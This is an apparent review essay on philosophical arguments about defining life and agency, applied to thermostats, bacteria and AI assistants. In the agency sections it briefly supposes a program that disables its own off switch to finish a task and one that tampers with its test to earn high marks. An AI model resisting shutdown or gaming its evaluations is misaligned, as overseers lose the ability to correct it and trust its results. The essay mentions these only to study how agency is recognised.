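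But the planetary scientists had two advantages over biologists. The Sun's planets range from small rocky worlds to gas giants, so even one system provided some variety, and physicists had good reason to think that gravity worked the same way everywhere. Still, knowing about gravity did not settle which objects are planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the category included the Sun and Moon until the Renaissance and briefly included asteroids in the nineteenth century. Astronomers adopted their current definition by a vote in 2006.

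Smith's comparison is therefore a good defence of working definitions. Astrobiologists can look for life without a perfect definition of it, just as astronomers looked for planets without a perfect definition of a planet. The comparison is less effective against the claim that nobody can yet give a theoretical definition of life, because the example of planets does not show how to get such a definition from a single case.

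### Machery's dilemma

Cleland allows that someone may eventually discover what life is. The philosopher Edouard Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, thinks that the project should stop. His argument is a dilemma, with these premises:

1. People who define life are trying to define either the folk concept, which everyone uses, or a scientific concept.
2. Folk concepts are not definitions, and no definition can capture the judgements people make with them unless it arbitrarily ignores some of those judgements.
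3. Different scientific disciplines will arrive at different definitions of life.
4. Nothing could show which of these is *the* definition of life.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, defining the folk concept is impossible. If premises 3 and 4 are true, scientists may be able to define life, but Machery thinks doing so is pointless. The same argument might apply to agency, since "agent" is also an everyday word and a technical term in several disciplines.

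Machery supports his first premise by showing how often scientists confuse the folk concept of life with the scientific one. They say they want a scientific definition, but reject one another's proposals by citing counterexamples such as mules or flames. He argues that a counterexample is fair only if both sides accept it. Since scientists disagree about the scientific concept, he concludes that they must be relying on the folk concept they share.

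That does not quite follow. Two biologists can agree that mules are alive without sharing a concept of life, just as early chemists could agree that a lake contained water. They can treat such cases as data for a theory to explain. Carnap's explication, which starts with the everyday use of a word and changes it for a particular purpose, is also hard to fit into Machery's two options. But Machery's argument still applies, because disciplines with different purposes could arrive at different explications.

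### The psychology of the folk concept

Machery's evidence about the folk concept comes mostly from research on concepts in general. Philosophers have spent two thousand years trying to define justice, knowledge and goodness without reaching agreement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even an ordinary concept such as painting has the same problem, since every proposed definition has a counterexample.

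In 1980, Fodor and colleagues tested whether people use definitions to understand words. To murder someone is, roughly, to kill them intentionally. If people understood "murder" through that definition, they should take longer to process it than "kill". The researchers found no such difference. A defender of definitions could explain this result by saying that people process a familiar definition as a single unit.

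Machery thinks this defence still leaves definitions with nothing to explain. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones. If everyone used a checklist of necessary conditions, it is unclear why typical members would be easier to classify. The main theories explain the difference in other ways. According to the *prototype* theory, people compare a thing with a summary of what is typical of the category. According to the *exemplar* theory, they compare it with particular members they remember. According to the *theory* theory, they choose the category that best explains the thing's features. According to other theories, concepts consist mostly of perceptual information, and some psychologists combine several of these views. None of these theories implies that something must have a particular property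 before people will call it alive.

This evidence is indirect, because the experiments Machery describes in detail concern other concepts, and he infers that the concept of life is probably similar. Differences in typicality also do not show that a concept has no definition, since they occur even for concepts that have one. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although everyone knew that both were odd.

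Machery can answer this objection. He accepts that people have definitions for a few concepts, such as prime numbers and bachelors, but says that they know these definitions and can state them. Hardly anyone can state a definition of life. This makes his conclusion about the folk concept convincing, even though the experiments do not prove it.

He also considers the more modest project of finding a definition that fits most of people's judgements and treating the rest as mistakes. But there are many ways to choose which judgements to ignore, and the judgements alone give us no basis for choosing. A definition by reproduction does better if we ignore the judgement that mules are alive, and so does a definition by energy use if we ignore the judgement that flames are not alive.

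None of this rules out a natural kind for scientists to discover. The folk concept of water was probably not a definition either, but chemists still discovered what water is. Machery accepts this, so he needs a separate argument about science.

### Many disciplines, many definitions

According to Machery, scientists want a definition of life so they can classify borderline cases, separate essential features from merely typical ones, and know what to look for or build. He argues that different disciplines will meet these needs with different definitions.

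Researchers on the origin of life study things simpler than any modern cell, so they want a definition that is not too restrictive. Artificial life researchers have reason to want a stricter one, because critics will not be impressed by a program that meets an easy standard. A definition based on evolution suits chemists who can watch molecules evolve in a laboratory, but not astrobiologists whose spacecraft will work for only a short time. Astrobiologists look for particular molecules as clues, while artificial life researchers usually want a definition that ignores what organisms are made of.

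He then considers ways of choosing among the resulting definitions, such as picking the one closest to the folk concept. But the scientific definitions will probably all count dogs as alive and rocks as not, and differ on viruses, where it is unclear whether the folk concept applies. It would also be odd to judge a scientific definition by its similarity to a concept that scientists had set aside as inadequate.

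Combining the definitions does not help either. Machery imagines that evolutionary biologists require properties A, B and C, astrobiologists require A, D and E, and artificial life researchers require B, D and F. If a living thing must meet all three definitions, it needs all six properties, which is stricter than any of the three definitions. If it only has to meet one, no property is necessary, because none appears in all three. Each combination is also another definition competing with the originals.

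The weakest part of Machery's argument is the prediction that disagreements will follow the boundaries between disciplines. He expects each discipline to resolve its internal disagreements because its members study the same phenomena with the same tools. But Boden and Bedau both wrote about artificial life, and they disagree about whether software could be alive. Astrobiologists and chemists, on the other hand, have shared the NASA definition for decades. Bender and colleagues compared definitions but did not test whether disagreement follows disciplines.

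Different purposes do not always require different definitions. Doctors, engineers and chemists use water for different purposes, but they can all accept that it is H₂O. Machery replies that there is rarely only one useful way to classify things in nature. Whether this is true of life depends on facts about living things that we do not yet know, and not only on how research is divided among disciplines.

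Even if Machery's prediction is correct, "pointless" is too strong, because several definitions might each be useful for a different purpose. Machery says he is sympathetic to letting each discipline use its own definition, but he thinks this concedes his main point, that nobody can choose between them. There would indeed be no single definition of life. But a definition can be useful in the search for life on Mars without covering software, as Joyce's reason for requiring chemistry shows.

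### Origin-of-life research without a definition

Szostak (2012), in *Attempts to Define Life Do Not Help*, makes the more practical argument that definitions of life are irrelevant to understanding its origin. The change from chemistry to biology took place in many stages, and each raises its own scientific questions, such as how the building blocks of RNA formed, how membranes enclosed them, or how the first cells divided. Deciding which stage to call the start of life would not help researchers answer these questions.

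This is compatible with Szostak's view that the NASA definition is "perfectly adequate" for the field, because a definition can be harmless without helping to explain anything.

However, a definition has influenced at least some experiments. Machery describes a 1998 paper in which Luther and colleagues, who worked on self-copying chemical systems, relied on Joyce's definition of life. They concluded that the copying should be exponential, because Darwinian selection appears to require it.

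The reason is mathematical. Suppose the amount *x* of a molecule grows exponentially, at a rate *kx*. If one type of molecule has a larger *k* than another, the ratio between them increases without limit, and the slower type's share falls towards zero. But in many experiments new copies stick to the molecules they were copied from, which blocks further copying. Growth then proceeds at a rate closer to *k*√*x*, so that

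*x*(*t*) = (√*x*₀ + *kt*/2)²,

where *x*₀ is the starting amount. Over time the ratio between two types approaches (*k*₁/*k*₂)². If the faster type has twice the slower type's *k*, the ratio approaches 4, and the slower type keeps about a fifth of the total indefinitely. Selection cannot eliminate it.

The definition thus gave chemists a specific target. Szostak could answer that they needed only an interest in Darwinian evolution and could have aimed for exponential growth without calling the result life. He would be right about the chemistry, but researchers also have to decide which transitions are worth explaining, and their idea of life affects that decision, as Shirt-Ediss complained about research on protocells. Szostak's claim is therefore convincing about explaining a particular stage, but less convincing about choosing which stages to study.

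### Life as one historical individual

Carlos Mariscal and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle (2020) think that the alternatives to definition have failed too. In *Life and life only*, they say that approaches such as listing features, identifying clusters of properties and waiting for other examples of life have intensified the debate rather than settled it. They propose that "Life", with a capital L, is the name of one historical individual, made up of the last common ancestor of known organisms and its descendants.

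An individual in this sense is a particular thing with a place in history, such as Napoleon or the French Revolution. Gold could form anywhere in the universe, but a revolution on another planet would not be the French Revolution, however similar it was. Biologists already treat groups of organisms this way when they classify them by descent. Snakes belong to the tetrapods, a name that means "four-footed", because their ancestors had four feet, even though snakes have since lost their legs.

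This approach makes several hard cases easy. A mule belongs to Life because of its ancestry, and so does *Sukunaarchaeum*, even though it has lost most of its metabolism. A program in Tierra does not belong, however well it evolves. Whether viruses belong depends on their origin, which is unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they may have begun as pieces of DNA that escaped from cells, as cells that lost most of their parts, or in some older way. In the first two cases they would have come from known organisms, but viruses older than the common ancestor would not.

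If only descendants of the last common ancestor count, the proposal has the odd consequence that this ancestor's own parents and neighbours were not part of Life. The ancestor was one member of a population and lived long after the first organism. Counting from an earlier ancestor would avoid this, but life may have had several origins whose descendants exchanged genes, so there might be no single starting point. Descent also cannot explain the difference between a living mule and a dead one.

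Treating Life as a single individual is most awkward for the search for life elsewhere. Earth and Mars exchange rocks, so a Martian microbe could be a distant relative and part of the same individual, but an unrelated microbe would not belong to Life even if it had a metabolism, cells and genes. Mariscal and Doolittle accept this, but think people should keep looking for "evolved complexity" in space and trying to create it in laboratories, without arguing about whether it counts as life.

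Someone planning a mission on that advice would still need to know what counts as evolved complexity, and the debate over assembly theory shows how hard complexity is to measure. The proposal also does not rule out that life is a natural kind. Every known organism could belong to one historical individual and also to a kind that has members elsewhere, just as the planets around the Sun share one history but belong to a category that includes planets around other stars. Mariscal and Doolittle have described something real, but they have not answered Langton's question about life as it could be.

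### Eliminativism

The science writer Ferris Jabr goes further and denies that there is a real division between living and non-living things. He came to think that his childhood cat and the roller coasters his brother built from a construction set were both machines, and that the cat was simply more complex. He argues that people drew a line at some level of complexity and called everything above it alive.

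Jabr supports this with borderline cases. The cells of a fallen leaf keep working for a while, so it is hard to say when the leaf dies. Tardigrades, a kind of microscopic animal, can dry out and survive for more than ten years without food or water. Joyce told Jabr that his argument that life is a concept was "perfect". Cleland disagreed, saying it was just as premature to conclude that life has no intrinsic nature as it was to define it.

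Cleland's answer is better. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but children and adults still differ. A gradual boundary between life and non-life would show that some cases have no definite answer, but it would not show that the categories correspond to nothing. Jabr's appeal to complexity also fails, because complexity separates a cat from a rock but not from a smartphone, which is complex too. To explain how the cat differs from the phone, he would have to mention that the cat grows, repairs itself and descends from other cats, which are properties people use to define life.

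In *Nothing is alive (we only say so)*, Benovsky gives a more careful philosophical argument that we should not believe in a property of being alive. He discusses Data, an android in *Star Trek* who can talk and play the violin. Once we know everything Data can do and what he is made of, Benovsky argues, being told that he is alive would teach us nothing more. He says that we can explain all our observations using more specific properties, such as being able to reproduce or convert energy, and that we should not believe in properties we do not need. He thinks people can go on using the word "alive" as a convenience.

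This argument seems to eliminate too much. Once we know what an animal eats and how it gets its food, calling it a predator adds no information. But "predator" is still a useful category, because ecologists can make generalisations about predators that would be hard to see in a list of everything each animal does. If living things have enough in common to support generalisations, "alive" is a useful category too.

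Benovsky also denies that finding more examples would help. He says that studying more alien organisms would give us more cases of reproduction or metabolism, but never the property of being alive itself. But more examples could show whether those properties occur together in unrelated organisms. On accounts such as Boyd's, which treat a kind as a cluster of properties, this would be evidence for a real category if they did. Benovsky's position would be stronger if unrelated organisms combined the properties in many different ways.

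Dupré also denies that life is a natural kind, though he does not deny that organisms are alive. He thinks organisms are processes rather than things, because they have to keep changing to exist. Many also depend so closely on one another that their boundaries are unclear. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and a microbe that uses sunlight, and whether it is one organism depends on whether the biologist is studying its ancestry or how it works. Dupré adds that a shared origin in evolution does not guarantee that living things have much in common. Films, sculptures and tubes of toothpaste all come from human activity, but there is little to say about them as a group.

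His examples show that organisms are hard to count, not that life is not a kind. Clouds are also hard to count, but every cloud on Earth contains water droplets or ice. His comparison with toothpaste is stronger, because evolution does produce very different things. But we cannot tell from one example of life whether evolution always produces some of the same features, such as metabolism.

Dupré's most practical point is that we may not need to know whether something is alive. We can find out what a virus does without settling the question. He thinks we would care more about whether a robot or an alien was conscious or intelligent than whether it was alive. This is persuasive for individual cases that we can study closely, but less helpful to someone deciding where to look for life.

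### Definitions as research tools

Most philosophers who defend definitions of life no longer claim that any single definition is correct. In *Is defining life pointless?* (2018), Leonardo Bich and Sara Green argue that critics such as Machery assume a definition has to classify everything as living or non-living, and they think many definitions have another use. What they call an operational definition builds criteria for life into a theoretical model that researchers can connect with what they can do or observe. The definition then helps researchers choose what to study and judge their results.

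Using Gánti's chemoton, for example, a chemist who has made a growing membrane can see that a metabolic cycle and a template are still missing, even if nobody agrees that the finished system would be alive. Bich and Green conclude that scientists could not give up such definitions without also giving up important research.

Machery could accept that the chemoton is useful and still ask why anyone should call it a definition of life rather than a model of a cell. The name may make no difference to a working chemist. But the model was useful partly because Gánti was trying to work out what the simplest living thing would need. Trying to define life can therefore produce something valuable even if the result is not an acceptable definition.

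In *Defending definitions of life* (2015), the biologist Lucas Mix argues that researchers need explicit definitions to understand one another, even if life is not a natural kind. He proposes using several, each with its own name. *Woese life*, after the microbiologist Carl Woese, covers things that share ancestry with known organisms. *Darwin life* covers things that evolve by natural selection, and *Haldane life*, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, covers things that maintain themselves through something like a metabolism.

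The table applies these rough descriptions to five cases. The classifications are the author's own, not Mix's.

| Case | Woese life | Darwin life | Haldane life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, as part of a population | Yes |
| Mule | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Virus particle | Unknown | Yes, as part of a population | No |
| Program in Tierra | No | Yes, as part of a population | No |
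| Unrelated microbe on another planet | No | Probably | Yes |

Two people who disagree about whether the virus is alive could agree on every entry in its row, and they would then know that they disagreed only about the word. If they disagreed about an entry, they would know what evidence to look for. Mix's categories still have problems, since "something like a metabolism" is as vague here as it was in the dispute between Farmer and Belin and their critics. They also leave open whether the three properties belong together, which Cleland would want a theory to explain.

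Mix's approach has most of the benefits of eliminativism without its drawbacks. It lets scientists ask the specific questions that Benovsky and Dupré prefer without having to deny that there is a deeper unity to discover. It also avoids Machery's problem of choosing between definitions, because researchers can keep several by giving each a different name.

There is a strong case that nobody can yet define life, if the aim is a theoretical definition that covers all possible life. Assembly theory has not supplied the theory this would need, though Smith's defence of working definitions does not require one. The claim that nobody will ever define life is plausible for the folk concept but unproven for science. Machery's prediction about disciplines, Dupré's point about the diversity of organisms and Jabr's borderline cases are all compatible with life being a natural kind. An organism unrelated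 to known life would provide much better evidence for or against that view.

The claim that definitions are useless is the least convincing of the three. Szostak is right that chemists can explain many steps in the origin of life without defining life. But scientists who avoid stating a definition may still rely on one, as the interpretation of the Viking results shows.

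## Competing definitions of agency

Researchers have also proposed many definitions of agency, and the main ones fall into three families. In *organisational* definitions, an agent is a system that maintains itself and has goals of its own. In *observer-based* definitions, an agent is a system that an observer can best understand by treating it as having goals. In *causal* definitions, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

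Applying these families of definitions to a thermostat, a bacterium and a language-model assistant shows how much they differ. The bacterium swims towards food by chemotaxis, or steering by changes in the concentration of a chemical. The assistant is a program trained to carry out people's requests, sometimes by operating other software. Verdicts on these cases are the author's own unless a source is named.

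### Organisational definitions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that earlier definitions took for granted what they should have explained. For example, a standard AI textbook defined an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition. The definition also relies on "perceiving" and "acting", which are about as hard to define as agency.

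Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and together sufficient:

- *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings and does not need an observer to decide where it begins and ends.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is an active source of changes in how it interacts with its environment.
- *Normativity.* The system regulates this interaction according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

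"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) uses examples to show that an agent must meet three conditions: it must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and act according to its own norms. Gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets its limits. A kitten being warmed by its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but serve none of its norms. A bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming meets all three conditions.

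Asymmetry was the hardest condition to make precise. It cannot mean supplying the energy for a movement, because a gliding bird uses the energy of the wind and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence do not work well either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it interact with the world in nearly the same way for most of the way down.

Their solution was that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment, then

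d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*),

where *Q* is the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. These equations treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), which applies only at certain times and in which *p* is some part of *Q*. The diver's muscles change *p* by taking the diver off the edge, and gravity does the rest. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether something is a condition or just another variable is often the modeller's choice.

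Their final definition describes a type of system that would meet all three conditions. An agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its interaction with its environment in ways that help sustain the organisation. "Autonomous" here means that the system is a network of processes, each of which depends on another in the network, makes another possible, and would run down in isolation. This idea comes from the same tradition as autopoiesis and the chemoton, but the processes do not have to be chemical. They could be patterns of activity in a brain, or habits that persist because people keep acting on them.

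Something could therefore be an agent without being alive. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not mention life. He also considers whether a group, or a person combined with a machine, could be an autonomous agent. Barandiaran and colleagues do think that any organism that has to regulate its interactions to survive is an agent.

The definition is less strict than autopoiesis about candle flames because it allows other kinds of process. A flame's heat vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces the heat, so each process would stop without the other. The flame arguably has the required network, but it seems to lack regulation, since it draws in air as it burns and does nothing different when air runs short. Excluding the flame thus depends on the idea of changing the conditions of an interaction, which Barandiaran and colleagues consider the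 least finished part of the definition.

A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because its parts do not keep one another going and its owner chose the temperature. The assistant does not meet the definition either. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to optimise, and developers train assistants to do roughly that. People also maintain the computers that an assistant runs on. Someone defending the assistant's agency would have to find a pattern in its behaviour that survives only because the assistant acts to preserve it.

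AI safety researchers may find this definition too demanding. If a program disables its own off switch to finish a task, they will want to predict what it does next regardless of whether the task came from the program or a developer. The origin of a goal matters more to someone who wants to explain how purposes arose in nature.

### Anticipation and control

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, say that the modern discussion of agency inherits the older question of what distinguishes the living from the non-living. Their answer to the older question is semantic closure, a system's ability to build its own interpreter. They think people use "agency" for several different capacities, and they separate four:

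- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the structures that keep it going, while matter passes through it.
- *Goal-directedness*: it tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival.
- *Agency*: it anticipates possible futures and changes its interaction with the environment accordingly.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild its own norms, and its ways of sensing and acting, so that what counts as survival changes.

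A cell that repairs its membrane after every leak could have the first two capacities without being an agent. To be one, it would need to do something like move away from a poison before the poison damaged it. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not regard the four as stages that evolution passes through in order, and they expect exceptions.

They object to definitions that identify agency with returning to a preferred state, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats all have stable patterns of behaviour. They apply this objection to Barandiaran and colleagues, which is not entirely fair, since *Defining Agency* already excludes the thermostat by requiring an agent's norms to come from within. The two sides disagree more clearly about whether an agent must anticipate.

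A bacterium detects only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling. A rising concentration is a sign of more food ahead, and the bacterium acts on it. If this counts as anticipation, requiring anticipation excludes few organisms that the older definition included; otherwise, many simple organisms are not agents. An AI assistant can write and revise a plan, so it may anticipate better than any bacterium, but it does not regenerate itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe anticipation in biological agency as building on self-maintenance, but the assistant has anticipation without self-maintenance.

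*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) separates persistence from control. It treats life as maintenance and closure, meaning that something keeps itself together as a stable unit. An agent must also have at least two courses of action that are within its resources and lead to measurably different futures outside it. A dormant seed, for example, may keep itself intact for years while having almost no control over anything else.

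Tsiokos measures control by *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that a system's actions can convey to the later state of the world. If a system has *n* possible actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, its empowerment is log₂ *n* bits, so two such actions give 1 bit and four give 2. Empowerment is 0 bits if the system has only one action or if all its actions lead to the same result.

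In simulations of a small ring-shaped world, Tsiokos found that persistence and control could change separately. Self-repair made the system behave like a stable object, while learning raised its median empowerment, a measure of control, from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. The simulations also included a case in which an outside schedule determined what happened. A model that wrongly treated the schedule as the system's own choice gave an empowerment of 1 bit, but the correct model gave 0.

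A thermostat has some control over the room if "on" and "off" are two actions open to it, but if its wiring and the temperature determine what it does, it never has more than one action. We can't use empowerment to decide which description is right, because we have to list the available actions before we can calculate it. The thermostat also does nothing to keep itself in existence. A bacterium has more control and does more to maintain itself, while an assistant that can operate software has a lot of control but relies on people to keep it in existence.

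Empowerment also measures what a system could bring about, not whether it is trying to bring anything about. A car's steering wheel and pedals make many outcomes possible even when the car is parked and has no destination. Tsiokos says that the simulations establish nothing about goals or real organisms.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance relies on what the thing's designer meant it to do. The *intentional stance* involves treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Roughly, in his view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand it.

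Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. In the *device* explanation, the system follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. In the *agent* explanation, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

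where *A* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible rules. An explanation does well if it made the observed behaviour likely in advance.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanation made each move depend on the previous move and on what was in front of the triangle, which allows 4²⁴ (more than 10¹⁴) different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability was about 99.9 percent. It was also classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, because a simple rule was unlikely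 to get it there.

In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fitted better if the agent explanation allowed only one goal, but the agent explanation fitted far better if the goal could change. The triangle's movements were the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the possibilities the observer considered.

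The choice of possible devices matters even more. If they include every computer program, one of them will take a goal and work out the best action. The device explanation then never has to be much longer than the agent explanation, whatever the system does. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time an agent spends planning, so everything may look like an agent unless agents are penalised too. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

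Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A bacterium's chemotaxis is also close to the edge, because the rule "change direction less often while the food is getting stronger" is as short as the goal "look for food". Describing the bacterium's behaviour as a whole would take many such rules, so the intentional stance is more useful there.

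The assistant is best compared to the paper's example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its components, a neural network, can play well just by reacting to the current position. Describing the network as a device would mostly mean listing a huge set of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. An assistant is also much easier to predict from its apparent aims than from its numbers. However, winning at Go is easy to define exactly and being helpful is not, so anyone doing the calculation for an assistant would first have to make many debatable choices about its goal.

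### The causal definition

The method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it. The paper also objects that the method cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to simplify.

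"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit fits this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not fit, since it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

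Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* and slips to the opposite one otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability *q*, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

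In the original set-up, *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.9, so choosing right gives a 70 percent chance and choosing left gives 30 percent. The table adds three variations and compares a mouse that knows about each change with a clockwork mouse that always goes right.

| Situation | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Informed mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9) | 70% | 30% | Right | Right |
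| Cheese usually on the left (*q* = 0.1) | 30% | 70% | Left | Right |
| Mouse usually slips (*p* = 0.25) | 30% | 70% | Left | Right |
| Cheese less often on the right (*q* = 0.6) | 55% | 45% | Right | Right |

Nobody could distinguish the two mice in the original situation, but only the informed mouse changes its choice when the cheese moves or the ice gets worse. The last row shows that a test can miss an agent if the change is too small to make another action better.

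The same method can reveal what the mouse wants. If the mouse gets the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up, it will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Cheese is the goal here because nothing else in the model depends on it. If the model included the mouse's hunger, the same test might show that cheese was only a means of relieving that hunger.

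Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action, even after the experimenter changes the situation. Real mice make mistakes, so the proof does not guarantee that the procedure gives correct results for them.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different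 environment, but the policy is fixed once training ends.

By this reasoning, a bacterium may be more like a thermostat than a mouse. If a chemical stopped being a sign of food, a bacterium with fixed responses would keep swimming towards it, although natural selection might produce descendants that did not. The bacterium would then be an agent only if we counted its evolution as part of the system. So the bacterium, which is Barandiaran and colleagues' clearest example of an agent, is a doubtful case under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

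An assistant's training is also over by the time people use it, which suggests the same conclusion as for other trained policies. But Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy to test because we can describe a change to them in words, and we can do the same with an assistant. If someone asks it to back up some files and mentions that the "save" command now deletes them, a competent assistant will use another command, adapting to a change in what its action does without retraining. For decisions like this, it meets the definition better than a bacterium does.

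This makes the definition attractive to people who study AI. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of it called "functional agency", and acknowledges that the AI community uses much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. The definition also suggests an experiment for the program that earns high marks by tampering with its test. Researchers could tell the program that tampering no longer raises its marks. If it switched to another way of raising them, that would be evidence that it was pursuing high marks. If it kept tampering, that would suggest a habit, though it could also mean that the program didn't believe the researchers.

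### Whether agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the system itself does not determine. They adapt the account in *Defining Agency* into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on the frame.

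Abel and colleagues mention that we could draw a thermostat's boundary in several ways. The table shows some of these boundaries for a thermostat that controls a heater.

| What is inside the boundary | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | A signal from the temperature sensor | A signal to the heater |
| The sensor and the switch | The temperature of the room | A signal to the heater |
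| The sensor, the switch and the heater | The temperature of the room, and fuel | Heat |
| All of these and the owner | The weather, fuel and the owner's bills | Heat, and payments |

A thermostat's switch by itself only passes on a signal, so it hardly seems to control anything. The sensor, switch and heater together keep the room warm. A system that also includes the owner would adapt if the heater began to cool the room, because the owner would have it repaired. Only this largest system would be an agent by the causal definition.

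*Source of action.* We say that a wrecking ball pushes a wall over, but that a bird flaps its own wings. Drawing this distinction in a causal model requires choosing which variables to include. If a model of a heating system includes only the switch and the room's temperature, the switch looks like the source of the heating. If we add the owner's choice of temperature, the owner looks like the source instead. Abel and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method depends on the choice of variables.

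*Goal.* We can attribute a goal to almost anything. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. A goal that assigns no value to any outcome makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

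*Adaptation.* A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it never changes the rule it follows. To say whether it adapts, we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any basic science of agency has to specify frames. This is good advice for anyone reporting that a system is or isn't an agent. But the examples don't justify their stronger description of the choices as "arbitrary", because two frames can give different answers even though one explains or predicts the system better. They recognise that we still need principles for choosing a frame, and suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could provide one. They leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work. Physics has rules for converting a passenger's speed relative to the train into their speed relative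 to the ground, but Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency.

Abel and colleagues also change the boundary condition they criticise. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own boundary, and a thermostat fails to do this wherever an observer draws the line. Redrawing the line therefore does not show that the condition depends on a frame. To show that, Abel and colleagues would need a case in which the test of mutually dependent processes gives more than one answer. A lichen might be such a case, because the fungus and its partner each form a self-maintaining network and also depend on each other. Abel and colleagues' argument about the other conditions is harder to answer, since Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often choose what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction.

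### Whether biology needs the concept

Some biologists and philosophers think that agency helps to explain development and evolution. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that agency is a concept without a research programme. They criticise the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and say there is no evidence that the concept could advance experimental research. They think biologists can better explain the behaviour attributed to agency with feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection.

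They also say that attributing a goal to an organism explains nothing unless we can detect the goal without relying on the outcome. If we say that a bacterium reached food because that was its goal, and our only evidence for the goal is that it reached the food, the explanation is circular.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replied that they had made a category error. He accepts that some supporters of agency have made exaggerated claims, but says that others regard it as something for biologists to explain, not as a rival to mechanisms or natural selection. Photosynthesis, too, is nothing more than a series of molecular events, but nobody thinks biologists should therefore give up the concept. Natural selection also doesn't remove the need to study how a goal works. Hunger evolved because it helps animals survive, but that does not explain how a brain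 represents hunger or how a hungry fox decides whether to chase a hare.

Ball calls the point about detecting goals a good one. He answers that researchers can study the decision-making circuits in a fox's brain, which exist whether or not the fox catches the hare. He thinks they could in principle study the mechanisms that govern simpler pursuers in a similar way.

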